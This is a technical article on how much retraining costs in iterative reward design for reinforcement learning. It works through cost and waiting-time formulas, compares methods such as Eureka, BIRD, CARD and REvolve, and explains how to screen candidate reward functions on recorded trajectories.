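# The cost of retraining agents in iterative reward design, and ways to avoid it

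## How reward functions are designed by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from repeated attempts which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number calculated by a reward function, which a human designer usually writes. Designers rarely get it right on the first try. They write a version, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then change the reward function and train another agent. Researchers call this iterative reward design. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Because every change requires a new training run, the time and computing power needed for retraining limit how many ideas a designer can test.

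### A robot arm and a button

This section introduces the vocabulary through one example, a robot arm that must press a button. The task comes from *Meta-World* (2019), a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm.

At each moment the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state. For the arm, the state is a list of 39 numbers. *Meta-World+*, a revision of the benchmark by McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), lists them as the position of the hand, how far the gripper is open, the position and orientation of up to two objects, the same quantities one moment earlier, and the location of the goal. The agent then chooses an action, which for the arm is four numbers. Three give the direction and distance to move the hand, and the fourth sets the gripper. One action and the simulator's response make up an environment step, the usual unit for measuring the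 amount of training. An attempt to press the button lasts up to 500 steps, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory.

The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It is usually a neural network that takes in a state and puts out a probability for each possible action. After every step the reward function returns a number, and the return is the sum of these numbers along the trajectory, often with later rewards discounted:

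return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

Training starts from a network with random weights. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. Then the agent makes another batch. A training run is this process for one policy and one reward function, over a set number of steps. A run of a million steps gives the arm 2,000 full-length attempts at the button.

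### Why a reward is hard to write

The obvious reward for the arm is a success flag, which is 1 when the button is within 2 cm of its pressed position and 0 otherwise. The benchmark uses the same test of success. This reward matches exactly what the designer wants, but an untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random and may never press the button. Every attempt then has a return of zero, so the learning algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from an attempt that came nowhere close.

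Designers therefore add shaping, extra terms that guide learning towards a goal the agent would rarely reach by chance. *Meta-World*'s built-in reward for pressing a button from above gives up to 5 points per step for bringing the closed hand to the button. Once the hand is within 3 cm, it gives up to 5 more, depending on how far down the button is. Almost any movement in the right direction now raises the reward.

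A dense reward of this kind is easier to learn from, but it is also easier to get wrong. Suppose a designer keeps the 5 points per step for closeness, replaces the pressing term with a single bonus of 100, and ends the attempt as soon as the button goes down. An arm that presses the button at step 50 collects at most 350 points. An arm that instead rests its hand on the button for the remaining 450 steps without pressing it collects about 2,250. Even if the learning algorithm worked perfectly, training on this reward would produce an arm that hovers at the button without pressing it.

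So a candidate reward must rank behaviour correctly, giving higher returns to the trajectories the designer prefers. It must also be learnable, meaning that training can find high-return behaviour within the steps available. The success flag ranks behaviour correctly but is barely learnable, while the reward with the bonus is learnable but gives hovering a higher return than pressing.

Two sensible dense rewards for the same task can differ greatly in how easily an agent learns from them. Meta-World has had two sets of rewards for the same tasks. In the older set, the reward for picking up and placing an object rises to about 1,200 at success. In the newer set, it stops at 10, and the scales are similar across tasks. McLean and colleagues trained several methods on ten tasks at once under each set. One method, PaCo, succeeded 26.2% of the time with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer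 ones. Two others gained 13.5 and 21.8 percentage points. They think this is probably because the network that predicts future returns works better when all tasks share a scale. This explanation applies most directly to a single network learning many tasks, so the gap might be smaller for an arm that learns only to press a button.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the designer's task a formal shape by separating the reward, which the agent learns to maximise, from the fitness, by which the designer judges the result. *Eureka* (2023), a method in which a language model writes the reward functions, adapted their definition into a form that later work has largely kept:

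R∗ ∈ argmax E[ F( A(R) ) ], where R ranges over all candidate rewards

It reads most easily from the inside out.

- R is one candidate reward function.
- A is the learning procedure. It takes a reward, trains an agent on it in the given environment, and returns a policy.
- F is the fitness, or task score. It takes a policy and returns a number, such as the share of attempts in which the arm presses the button.
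- E is the average over chance, because two runs on the same reward start from different random weights and end in different policies.
- argmax picks out the candidates for which that average is highest. R∗ is any one of them, since several may tie.

In F(A(R)), the term A(R) stands for an entire training run. Scoring a finished policy on ten attempts takes at most 5,000 environment steps, while producing that policy may take a million. Estimating the average E takes several such runs per candidate, each from a different random starting point, or seed. The designer normally can't skip the training. *STRIDE* (2025), which applies the same definition to walking robots, specifies that the designer can obtain the fitness only by evaluating a policy. *RDA* (2026) rewrites the problem for cases where no success flag exists, replacing F with a score for how well the behaviour matches a written or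 filmed instruction, but each candidate still requires a training run.

Even when the designer already has the fitness measure F, searching for a separate reward function R∗ can produce better agents than training on F directly. Singh and colleagues showed this in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Rewarding only the events that raise fitness did very poorly. The best function gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, so a hungry agent gained 0.04 by quenching its thirst, although drinking did not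 itself raise fitness. When this bonus was too large, agents kept themselves well watered but ate too seldom.

So the best reward makes up for the learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) built on that idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, arguing that designers should choose an agent's goals to serve their own, even where the two differ. Searching for rewards took a lot of computation from the beginning. A single lifetime for each of the 3,240 candidates comes to 243 million steps, and the real total was higher because Singh and colleagues averaged over many sampled grids and tried several settings of the learning algorithm.

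Booth and colleagues later gave a version of this grid to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning and asked them to train the best agent they could. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was the right one, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The most common mistake was to score each situation separately without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reasonable-sounding +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever, so more training would not have fixed the problem.

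How well an agent learns from a reward function also depends on the learning procedure. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the grid and ranked the functions by the resulting task score. When they repeated this with only the discount factor changed, from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A toy grid probably exaggerates the effect. On the robot arm, the methods that McLean and colleagues tested on many tasks at once at least agreed on which set of rewards was better. Some effect is still to be expected, because the formula defines R∗ as the best reward for a particular learning procedure, A, so a designer who changes the algorithm may have to search again.

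### One turn of the loop

In practice, designers approach R∗ by repeatedly proposing a reward function, training an agent on it, evaluating the result and revising the function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing automated versions of this loop. It describes one full iteration on a Meta-World button-press task, with a language model replacing the human designer and Eureka as the method.

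The model starts from a description of the task and the environment's source code, but does not see the reference reward that ships with the benchmark. It writes eight candidate rewards, A to H, as short Python functions. Such functions are mostly weighted sums, and the terms in this run had names like reach, press and center. All eight candidates pass a quick check that their code works.

Training comes next and takes nearly all the computation. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trains one policy on each candidate for a million environment steps, eight million in all. Eureka then evaluates each policy to get its task score. The policy trained on reward A presses the button in 89% of attempts, while the one trained on reward H never presses it. The same model wrote both rewards from the same instructions, and both passed the check, so Eureka had no reason to prefer either one before this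 evaluation. Because each candidate gets only one training run, a gap of a few points could easily be due to luck, but a gap this large is unlikely to be.

To revise the reward, Eureka keeps A, drops the other seven candidates, and gives the model a summary of how each term of A changed during training. A term that never changes, for instance, may be one the agent cannot influence or has no reason to pursue. The model uses the summary to revise A into A′, and the next round begins. Seven million of the eight million training steps went into the dropped rewards. The policy that learned to press the button under A also goes unused, because Eureka trains each new candidate from random weights.

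A person designing rewards by hand repeats the same loop with fewer candidates at a time. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, researchers in the field jokingly call this "graduate student descent".

Work on automated reward search has mostly improved how candidate rewards are proposed. Singh and colleagues tried every combination on a coarse list, which works only when a reward has a handful of adjustable numbers. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) used evolutionary search over reward functions written as small programs. Other researchers adjusted the reward by gradient steps while the agent was learning, or tuned the weights of terms that a person had already chosen. Free search over programs took a great many evaluations, and the methods that needed fewer worked only within a fixed family of rewards or with access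 to the agent's inner workings. From 2023 onwards, Eureka and a similar method called Text2Reward used language models to propose rewards, since these models can read the environment's code and draw on what they have learned about programming. Good candidates are now easy to generate, but testing each one still takes a training run.

Alternatives to full retraining act at different points of the loop. Some screen candidate rewards before training. A designer can check each candidate against recorded trajectories, or measure its distance from a trusted reference reward, and train only with those that pass. These checks take little compute because they only calculate rewards on existing data. For the same reason, they test whether a reward ranks trajectories correctly but give little evidence of whether an agent can learn from it. A reward that only signals success would pass easily, even though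 it can be hard to learn from.

Other methods shorten the training step. The designer can stop weak candidates early and give their training steps to stronger ones, or use a warm start, in which a new run begins from an earlier policy. A′ would then begin with a policy that already makes the arm press the button. Training on the new reward can also reuse stored experience from past runs. Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains once, before any reward exists, and then produces a policy for each later reward without further training. With a language model, the designer can draw many answers from the current model and keep those that the new reward scores highest, to preview where training would lead. All of these methods estimate or approximate F(A(R)), and measuring it requires a full training run on the chosen reward.

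## Estimating what retraining will cost

A designer can estimate the cost of a reward search before starting it, by counting the training runs and multiplying by the price of one:

training cost = restarts × rounds × candidates per round × seeds × steps per run × cost per step

total cost = training cost + final runs + model queries + human review

The first four factors multiply to give the number of policies the search trains. Seeds is the number of runs each candidate gets, and restarts is the number of times the designer repeats the whole search. Restarts are easy to leave out, but a budget for a single search is often too small. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that automated reward design has high variance and that the average candidate fails, so a designer needs several attempts to find the good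 ones.

The designer chooses all of these numbers except the time per step, which has to be measured. The simplest way is to train one policy on any plausible reward, using the machine that will do the work, and divide the run time by the number of steps. Some algorithms only collect data at the start, so the pilot run should continue well past that phase to avoid underestimating the time per step. Run times also differ between candidates. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), which tests language-model agents as reward designers, gives the average minutes per candidate for each task and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The upper end of such a range is safer for planning, because a round ends only when its slowest run does.

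The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for an hour. A GPU, or graphics processor, is the chip that does most of the computation in large training runs.

### Worked budgets

In the published Eureka experiments, the language model wrote 16 candidate reward functions per round for five rounds, and each candidate got one training run. One search therefore trained 80 policies, or fewer when some of the code failed to run. Eureka repeated the search five times per task, for up to 400 policies, and then trained five more on the final reward to evaluate it. According to *Eureka*, a single search took less than a day on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. A search therefore took less than 192 GPU-hours, the five searches for one task less than 960, and the searches for all 29 tasks less than about 28,000. The true totals are probably much lower, since balancing a pole on a cart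 takes far less training than passing an object between two robot hands.

Researchers commonly use one seed during the search and several at the end. *Beyond Scripted Search*, for example, uses one seed for every candidate and five more for each winner. Using three seeds per candidate would triple the largest part of the cost.

BIRD's standard search is smaller, with five rounds of eight candidates and a million steps for each:

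1 restart × 5 rounds × 8 candidates × 1 seed × 1,000,000 steps = 40 million steps

Each search produces 40 trained policies. On Meta-World, the benchmark with the button-pressing arm, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts the total time for 800 searches at about 4,200 hours, with each search using eight processor cores and no GPU. That is roughly eight minutes per policy and a little over five hours per search, so a designer with a good desktop computer could finish a search in an afternoon.

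At that price, the language model may cost more than the training. The BIRD experiments used about 2.2 billion tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) over roughly 1,500 searches, an average of 1.5 million tokens and 130 model calls per search. If a million tokens cost $10 and a processor core costs $0.05 an hour, the model costs $15 per search and training on Meta-World costs about $2. Methods that show videos to a model use more tokens than methods that read a success rate. On slower simulators, training is again the larger cost.

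Human review adds working hours and delays the search. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2025) uses people to judge behaviour that is hard to score, such as good driving. It keeps a population of reward functions, and GPT-4 produces new ones by altering one parent or combining two. People watch pairs of videos and pick the better policy, and their preferences become the task score that decides which reward functions survive. Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation for seven generations, making 1,400 comparisons. The clips last 30 to 40 seconds, so at about a minute per pair the evaluators spent about 23 hours watching. Each generation also has to wait until people have judged the previous one.

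### From seconds to days per run

The time a single run takes varies more than any other factor. The fastest simulators run thousands of copies of the robot at once on one GPU, so the agent gathers as much experience in a second as a single copy would in many minutes. Eureka needed such a simulator, Isaac Gym, to make 80 runs per search practical.

Training times for simulated humanoid robots have fallen quickly. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) noted in *FastTD3* that leading algorithms had failed many tasks in HumanoidBench, a collection of simulated humanoid tasks, even after 48 hours of training. Their algorithm solved a range of these tasks in under three hours on one A100 GPU. It runs many environments in parallel, learns from unusually large batches of 32,768 stored transitions, and predicts the spread of possible returns as well as their average. They wanted faster training partly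 because reward design takes repeated rounds of shaping and retraining.

Walking takes even less time to train. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), which describes a robot for industrial safety patrols, reports that an ordinary PPO run for a walking humanoid takes 30 to 45 minutes on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, December 2025) reports 15 minutes on the same card, even with rough ground and repeated pushes. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) reports 46 seconds on four H100 data-centre GPUs. XSoma learns a model of how the robot moves and improves the policy on short sequences imagined by that model, so it needs only an eighth of the simulator steps. At that speed, training 40 candidates would take about half an hour.

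Training will not always be this fast. In the 15-minute work, walking took one GPU, but following a long dance motion took four. Policies meant for real robots also need domain randomization, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy can handle hardware that differs from the simulator. Seo and colleagues write that with such additions, humanoid training again takes several hours under standard methods. They add that each test on a real robot tends to expose errors in the simulator, and fixing those means retraining even if the reward was right.

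The best reward depends on the learning algorithm, so switching to a faster algorithm can mean searching for a reward again. In the FastTD3 experiments, a reward tuned for PPO produced a natural walk with PPO but abrupt arm movements with FastTD3. Stronger penalties smoothed the FastTD3 gait but made PPO walk too slowly. The new search is at least faster because each run is short. The 15-minute recipe also uses fewer than ten reward terms, while humanoid rewards often have more than 20, so there are fewer weights to tune and fewer candidates to train.

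Many standard tasks fall in the middle of the range. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports 65 to 75 minutes per run for three simple simulated bodies, each on an eighth of an H100. The 75-minute run had 200,000 steps, while the runs of 65 and 68 minutes had a million each. The paper's proposed method, which checks for signs of reward hacking during training, took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Adding such a safeguard to every candidate multiplies the training time of the whole search accordingly.

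BIRD's totals also show that step counts don't reliably predict GPU time. Its Assistax tasks, in which a simulated robot helps a person eat or scratch an itch, use 20 million steps per policy, and a full search takes about 7.5 GPU-hours. A HumanoidBench search takes about 24 GPU-hours with a twentieth of the steps. Each HumanoidBench step therefore takes around 60 times as much GPU time, partly because Assistax runs simulation and learning together on the GPU, which HumanoidBench does not support.

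*REvolve*'s driving task is at the slow end. The agent drives through a detailed simulated town, which it sees through a camera. Hazra and colleagues trained the 16 policies of each generation on 16 A100s, which took about 50 hours for only 500,000 steps per policy. Simulation and learning together ran at fewer than three steps per second for each policy. Seven generations come to 112 policies, about two weeks of training and 5,600 GPU-hours. Even on simpler physics tasks, controlling a humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand, each generation took about 24 hours because every policy trained for five million steps. They repeated the experiments with only two seeds because of the computation required.

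| Setting | Hardware for one run | Time per run | GPU-hours for 40 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking, *XMimic and XSoma* | four H100s | 46 seconds | 2 |
| Assistax, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | one H200 | about 11 minutes | 7.5 |
| Humanoid walking, Seo and colleagues | one RTX 4090 | 15 minutes | 10 |
| HumanoidBench, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | one H200 | about 35 minutes | 24 |
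| Humanoid and robot hand, Hazra and colleagues | one A100 | 24 hours | 960 |
| Driving, Hazra and colleagues | one A100 | 50 hours | 2,000 |

These GPUs differ in speed, so only the large gaps mean much. Between walking and driving the gap is about a thousandfold.

A physical robot can't run faster than real time. At 50 actions per second, a million steps take about five and a half hours, and BIRD's 40 million would take more than nine days, even without pauses for falls, resets or repairs. But in 2022 Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine reported a robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes. Forty candidates at that speed would still need over 13 hours of robot time, and some would teach the robot to move violently.

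The same formula applies to language models. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) reports that a search takes 40 to 128 training runs. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 50 short runs took about 40 hours in total on one GPU.

### Waiting time and total compute

More GPUs let a designer train several candidates at once, but each candidate still needs the same amount of computation. *REvolve*'s driving task used 16 GPUs for 50 hours per generation, or 800 GPU-hours. On a single GPU, the same generation would take 800 hours, more than a month, and renting by the hour would cost about the same.

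Waiting time follows a separate formula:

waiting time = rounds × (candidates per round ÷ runs at once, rounded up) × time per run

Waiting time grows with the number of rounds however many machines there are, because the designer or model needs the results of one round before writing rewards for the next. *REvolve*'s driving search would still last 350 hours with a hundred GPUs, and most of the GPUs would sit idle. With enough machines, a search with more candidates in fewer rounds finishes sooner. On most Meta-World tasks, BIRD found little difference in quality between these wide searches and deep searches of the same size, which have more rounds with fewer candidates in each.

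Sometimes several runs fit on one GPU. Each Eureka run needed at most 8 GB of memory, so all 16 candidates in a round would fit on four V100s, an older model that university labs often have. The search would take longer than on eight A100s.

Splitting a run across several GPUs also shortens the wait, but the speedup can overstate how much compute a method saves. XSoma reaches its walking target 12.3 times sooner than FastSAC, one of the algorithms in the 15-minute recipe, but it used four GPUs and FastSAC used one. XSoma therefore needed about 3 minutes of GPU time, roughly a third of FastSAC's 9.5. The 12.3-fold speedup matters to a designer who wants a shorter wait, while the bill depends on GPU time.

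### What the extra runs buy

A search that trains 40 policies should find a better reward than one that trains four, but it is rarely possible to tell from papers on reward search how much better. They use different language models, learning algorithms and tasks, so a higher score may not be due to the search. The BIRD benchmark removes most of these differences. It describes each method in a short file of settings for how to write candidate rewards, train policies, evaluate them and choose which to keep. Methods that share a setting also share the code for it. BIRD includes 14 published methods in this form.

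*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these methods on 21 tasks from four collections. The same language model wrote every reward, all methods used the same learning algorithm within each collection, and five of the six trained 40 policies per search. Each method ran ten searches per task on Meta-World and MuJoCo, and five on Assistax and HumanoidBench. *REvolve*, using an automatic score instead of human judges, did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. Among the others, no method was consistently better than another by more than the statistical uncertainty. *REvolve* trained 40 policies per search, about a third of the 112 in its original experiments.

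Later rounds also brought smaller gains. This is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round or two the model mainly adjusts the weights. In Hazra and colleagues' longer searches, scores similarly levelled off by the fifth of seven generations. On the driving task, the last two generations used about 1,600 GPU-hours.

CARD does much less training than the other methods in the comparison. It writes one candidate per round, skips training on candidates that fail a check against recorded trajectories, and trains four policies per search where the others train 40. It used about a tenth of the environment steps and scored lower, but by less than a tenfold difference in training would suggest. The BIRD paper takes this as a sign that adding more candidates to each round brings diminishing returns.

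That reading is plausible, but CARD also differs from the other methods in what it shows the language model and how much of the earlier conversation it keeps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. On MuJoCo, CARD's check passes every reward and so did little to save training. The saving there came from writing one candidate at a time. CARD ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo, and on six of the ten Meta-World tasks the published methods were already close to the maximum score. Where almost any sensible reward works, four attempts will do nearly as well as 40. Nobody has shown that the same holds for Assistax or HumanoidBench, let alone for driving.

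BIRD lists computational efficiency among the topics it leaves out and expects that there is much room to improve it. Its results do suggest that a designer should look for improvements that need no extra training runs before adding more runs. Of the 30 separate design choices it tested, only four clearly helped, and none of them requires another training run: keeping the version of the policy that earned the highest return during training, summarizing the feedback, judging candidates by task success, and showing the model its last four turns. ERA-S and ERA-U, two new methods that combine simple choices of this kind, ranked first and second overall with the same 40 policies per search.

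A better learning algorithm can also make part of the search for a reward unnecessary. BIRD uses PPO with default settings on Meta-World because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between rewards in a benchmark. But a designer who only wants a working policy should try the stronger learner first.

### When plain retraining is affordable

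The alternatives to retraining only estimate the task score, so they are worth using when retraining takes too long or costs too much. A reasonable test is whether a search of 40 policies, in five rounds of eight, would finish overnight at a price the designer is willing to pay several times, since the first search may fail.

For a 12-hour night, the waiting-time formula limits each run to 18 minutes on one machine that trains one policy at a time, or to nearly two and a half hours with eight such machines. The button-pressing arm fits the 18-minute limit on a desktop computer, and humanoid walking fits it on one gaming GPU. HumanoidBench takes 35 minutes per run, so it needs two GPUs.

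If the search would exceed the limit by a factor of two or three, the designer can drop the later rounds or train fewer candidates in each. CARD's results suggest that even a tenfold cut may be tolerable on easy tasks, though it is risky on hard ones. If the search exceeds the limit by more than that, cutting the number of runs is not enough. Training only four policies on the driving task would take 200 GPU-hours, and more than eight days if they had to be trained one after another. For tasks like that, and for most work on physical robots, the designer needs ways to reject candidates before training or to learn more from each run.

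## Screening candidates on recorded trajectories

Every training run leaves recordings of what the agent did, and a designer can use them to test the next candidate reward function before training on it. The designer runs the candidate's code over the stored states and actions, adds up the rewards for each attempt, and checks whether the better attempts score higher. A hundred attempts of 500 steps each need 50,000 reward calculations, which take seconds.

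The recordings must include everything the candidate's code reads. For instance, a reward that depends on contact forces can't be calculated from recordings that contain only positions.

### How CARD tests a candidate

CARD, the method that trained only four policies per search in the BIRD comparison, includes a simple version of this test. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, call it Trajectory Preference Evaluation. It needs no reference reward and no human judge, only a label on each stored attempt for success or failure. A reward is order-preserving, in their definition, if it scores every success above every failure:

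lowest average reward per step among the successes > highest average reward per step among the failures

They use the average reward per step because an episode often ends as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed attempt runs to the time limit and can collect a higher total just by lasting longer. For example, an attempt that succeeds after 100 steps at 0.6 per step totals 60, while a failure at 0.4 per step over 500 steps totals 200, even though the successful attempt has the higher average.

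Their formula also discounts later rewards before dividing by the length, which would favour short attempts under any positive reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward of 1 averages 0.79 over 50 steps but only 0.20 over 500. The returns in their published logs are too large to be discounted, so the code probably omits the discount. A designer who copies the test should omit it too.

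The test fits into CARD's loop as follows:

1. A language model writes a reward. CARD trains a policy on it without any test, since there are no recordings yet, and stores 100 attempts by that policy.
2. The model revises the reward, using a summary of the training results.
3. CARD scores the stored attempts with the revised reward. It pairs successes with failures and counts the pairs in which the success has the higher average.
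4. If the share of correct pairs is above 0.8, the candidate passes. CARD trains a policy on it, stores the new attempts and sends the model another summary of training.
5. If the share is lower, CARD skips the training. It sends the model the share of correct pairs, along with the rewards along one successful and one failed attempt, and asks for another revision.

The threshold makes the test more lenient than the definition. Suppose the stored successes average 0.62, 0.55 and 0.31 per step under a candidate, and the failures average 0.40 and 0.20. Of the six success-failure pairs, only the success at 0.31 and the failure at 0.40 are in the wrong order. Five correct pairs out of six is 0.83, so the candidate passes. It still breaks the strict definition, because the lowest success is below the highest failure. Some leniency is sensible, since a lucky or clumsy success can have a low average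 even under a good reward.

Sun and colleagues also describe rewards that failed the test on a task in which a robot must lift a cube. The first reward taught the agent to grasp the cube and hold it without lifting. The language model responded by rewarding height and quadrupling the penalty for distance between gripper and cube. Under this second reward, a stored success averaged −1.64 per step, lower than a stored failure at −0.17. CARD therefore skipped training on it, and the model halved the penalties and raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10. The third reward also failed the test, with the success averaging −0.82 and the failure −0.08.

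The total for the successful attempt halved exactly, from −170.08 to −85.04, as the penalties did. The fivefold increase in the lifting weight had no effect on the total, so the lifting term must have been zero throughout a recording of a successful lift. That suggests an error in the stored states or in how the code recalculated the reward. Printing each term's total for one known success before trusting any result would reveal this kind of mistake.

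### How much training the test saves

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, six from Meta-World and six from ManiSkill2, a similar collection, with five seeds per task. Policies trained on CARD's rewards did better than those trained on expert-written rewards on three tasks and about as well on seven others. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. A training run took between half an hour and four hours on one gaming GPU, depending on the task.

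Little of this saving comes from the test. CARD made two revisions in these experiments, so the language model wrote three rewards. According to the paper's description, CARD trains on the first reward without testing it, tests the second, and returns the third, so the test can skip at most one training run. The pseudocode also tests the first reward, using recordings from that reward's own policy, and trains on it again if it passes. Read literally, the pseudocode allows three runs before the final reward. The test can skip two of them, but one of those only repeats the first run. In both versions, CARD returns the final reward without testing it.

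Eureka's published setup trains up to 80 policies per search. CARD writes one candidate per round and stops after two revisions, which reduces that to two or three, and screening on trajectories then saves at most one or two more. The smaller search also explains most of the token savings, since CARD queries the model three times and Eureka 96 times.

The test would save more training runs in a wider search. In BIRD's standard search of five rounds with eight candidates each, the designer has to train on the first eight but can screen the other 32. If half of those failed, the search would need 24 runs instead of 40. Whether this saving is worthwhile depends on how often the test rejects a reward that would have trained well. Sun and colleagues report no training runs on rejected candidates, so their results don't show how often this happens.

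The closest evidence comes from an ablation on three Meta-World tasks, which removed one part of the method at a time: the summary of training, the step-by-step detail from trained policies, or the feedback that follows a failed test. Performance dropped significantly in each case. The feedback from a failed test therefore seems to help the language model write a better reward, which is useful even if the test is poor at predicting which rewards will train badly.

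A third revision improved results on hard tasks such as unlocking a door, but made them considerably worse on pressing a handle sideways and turning a faucet. CARD returns its latest reward even if an earlier one was better, so a designer should keep the earlier policies for comparison.

### Bad rewards that pass

A candidate can pass this test perfectly and still give the agent nothing to learn from. The simplest example is the success flag, which averages 0.01 per step for a success after 100 steps and 0 for a failure. It puts every pair in the right order, yet an untrained arm may never earn the reward. The test misses this problem because the recordings already contain successes, which a new agent would have to find for itself.

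Any candidate reward will pass the screen if the designer adds a large enough bonus for success. Suppose a candidate's other terms always lie between −1 and 1 per step, and the designer adds a one-time success bonus of more than 1,000. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the bonus raises the average reward per step of every success by more than 2, which is enough to put the worst possible success above the best possible failure. The candidate would pass even if its other terms were random numbers or rewarded the arm for moving away from the button.

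A language model can easily find this fix when told that successes score too low. After a failed test on the door-unlocking task, the model added a large success reward, and the success rate then rose significantly. In the same revision, it changed the reward for closing the gripper and removed a rotation term that had not helped. The reward still guided the arm towards the lock, so the agent could learn from more than the bonus.

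A simple precaution is to score the candidate reward function again without its success term. If the remaining terms still give higher rewards to attempts that came close, they can guide the agent before its first success. If the candidate's score falls to chance, its earlier score depended on the success term.

Averaging per step can hide a different fault, because training maximises the total. For example, the earlier reward made hovering at the button earn more than pressing it. If the hand starts next to the button, an arm that presses at step 50 averages 7 points per step, and one that hovers for all 500 steps averages 5. The candidate passes on averages, although hovering still earns the higher total. When success ends the episode during training, a designer should check totals too. A candidate that passes on averages but fails on totals probably rewards the agent for delaying.

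### Ranking the failures too

Success and failure are only two grades, and a person watching the recordings can usually give more. One failed attempt may have touched the button while another never came near it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to calculate a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It needs no trusted reward for comparison, unlike distance measures such as EPIC. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the candidate ranks them by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

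coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the candidate, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic that equals 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. It also works on a partial ranking, so the person doesn't have to compare every pair.

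Their example is a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of correct pairs, minus one, so CARD's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.6.

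The coefficient handles both of the bad rewards above better than CARD's test does. It uses total returns, so the hovering reward puts its pairs in the wrong order. It also penalizes ties, which lowers the score of a bare success bonus. Suppose a person ranks six attempts from best to worst, two successes and four failures. The bonus orders all eight pairs of a success and a failure correctly, but it ties the two successes and ties the four failures, making seven tied pairs. The coefficient is 8/√(15 × 8), or 0.73. A reward that matched the whole ranking, including the order of the near misses, would score 1, but this difference appears only if someone has ranked the failures.

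Robotics researchers already use scores of this kind when training on every version of a reward is impractical. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026), which trains reward models for robot manipulation, had people grade 250 recorded attempts at five tasks, with partial credit allowed. It then measured the Kendall correlation between these grades and the average reward from each model. Before running reinforcement learning, the researchers used the results to decide how much data to train the reward models on. The recordings came from two policies that weren't used to produce the models' training data, so a model could not score well by memorising one policy's behaviour.

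When nobody has graded the recordings, a few expert demonstrations can replace the grades. *PROF* (2025), a method for learning from demonstrations without a simulator, scores a candidate by how often it gives the expert's trajectories a higher reward than ungraded recordings and noisy copies of trajectories. A weakness is that some of the ungraded recordings may be as good as the expert's.

### Choosing the recordings

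All the recordings in a comparison should start from the same state, because otherwise potential-based shaping can change their ranking. Shaping is a standard way to add guidance to a reward without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as closeness to the button, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory that never ends, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If all trajectories start in the same state, each return changes by the same amount and the ranking is preserved. Muslimani and colleagues prove that when the starting states differ, some choice of Φ will reverse the order of a pair, so a change that leaves the best policy unchanged could still lower the reward's score. Real recordings end, which leaves a term for the final state, so the cancellation is only approximate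 when episodes are short.

The recordings should also differ in quality. If they all come from one trained policy, they cover only a small part of what an agent might do, and a reward can be badly wrong everywhere else. Muslimani and colleagues suggest using agents partly trained on several rewards. In their study, they drew four trajectories each from low, middle and high bands of task scores. Human demonstrations would also work. Even a varied set can't reveal an exploit that no recorded agent has found.

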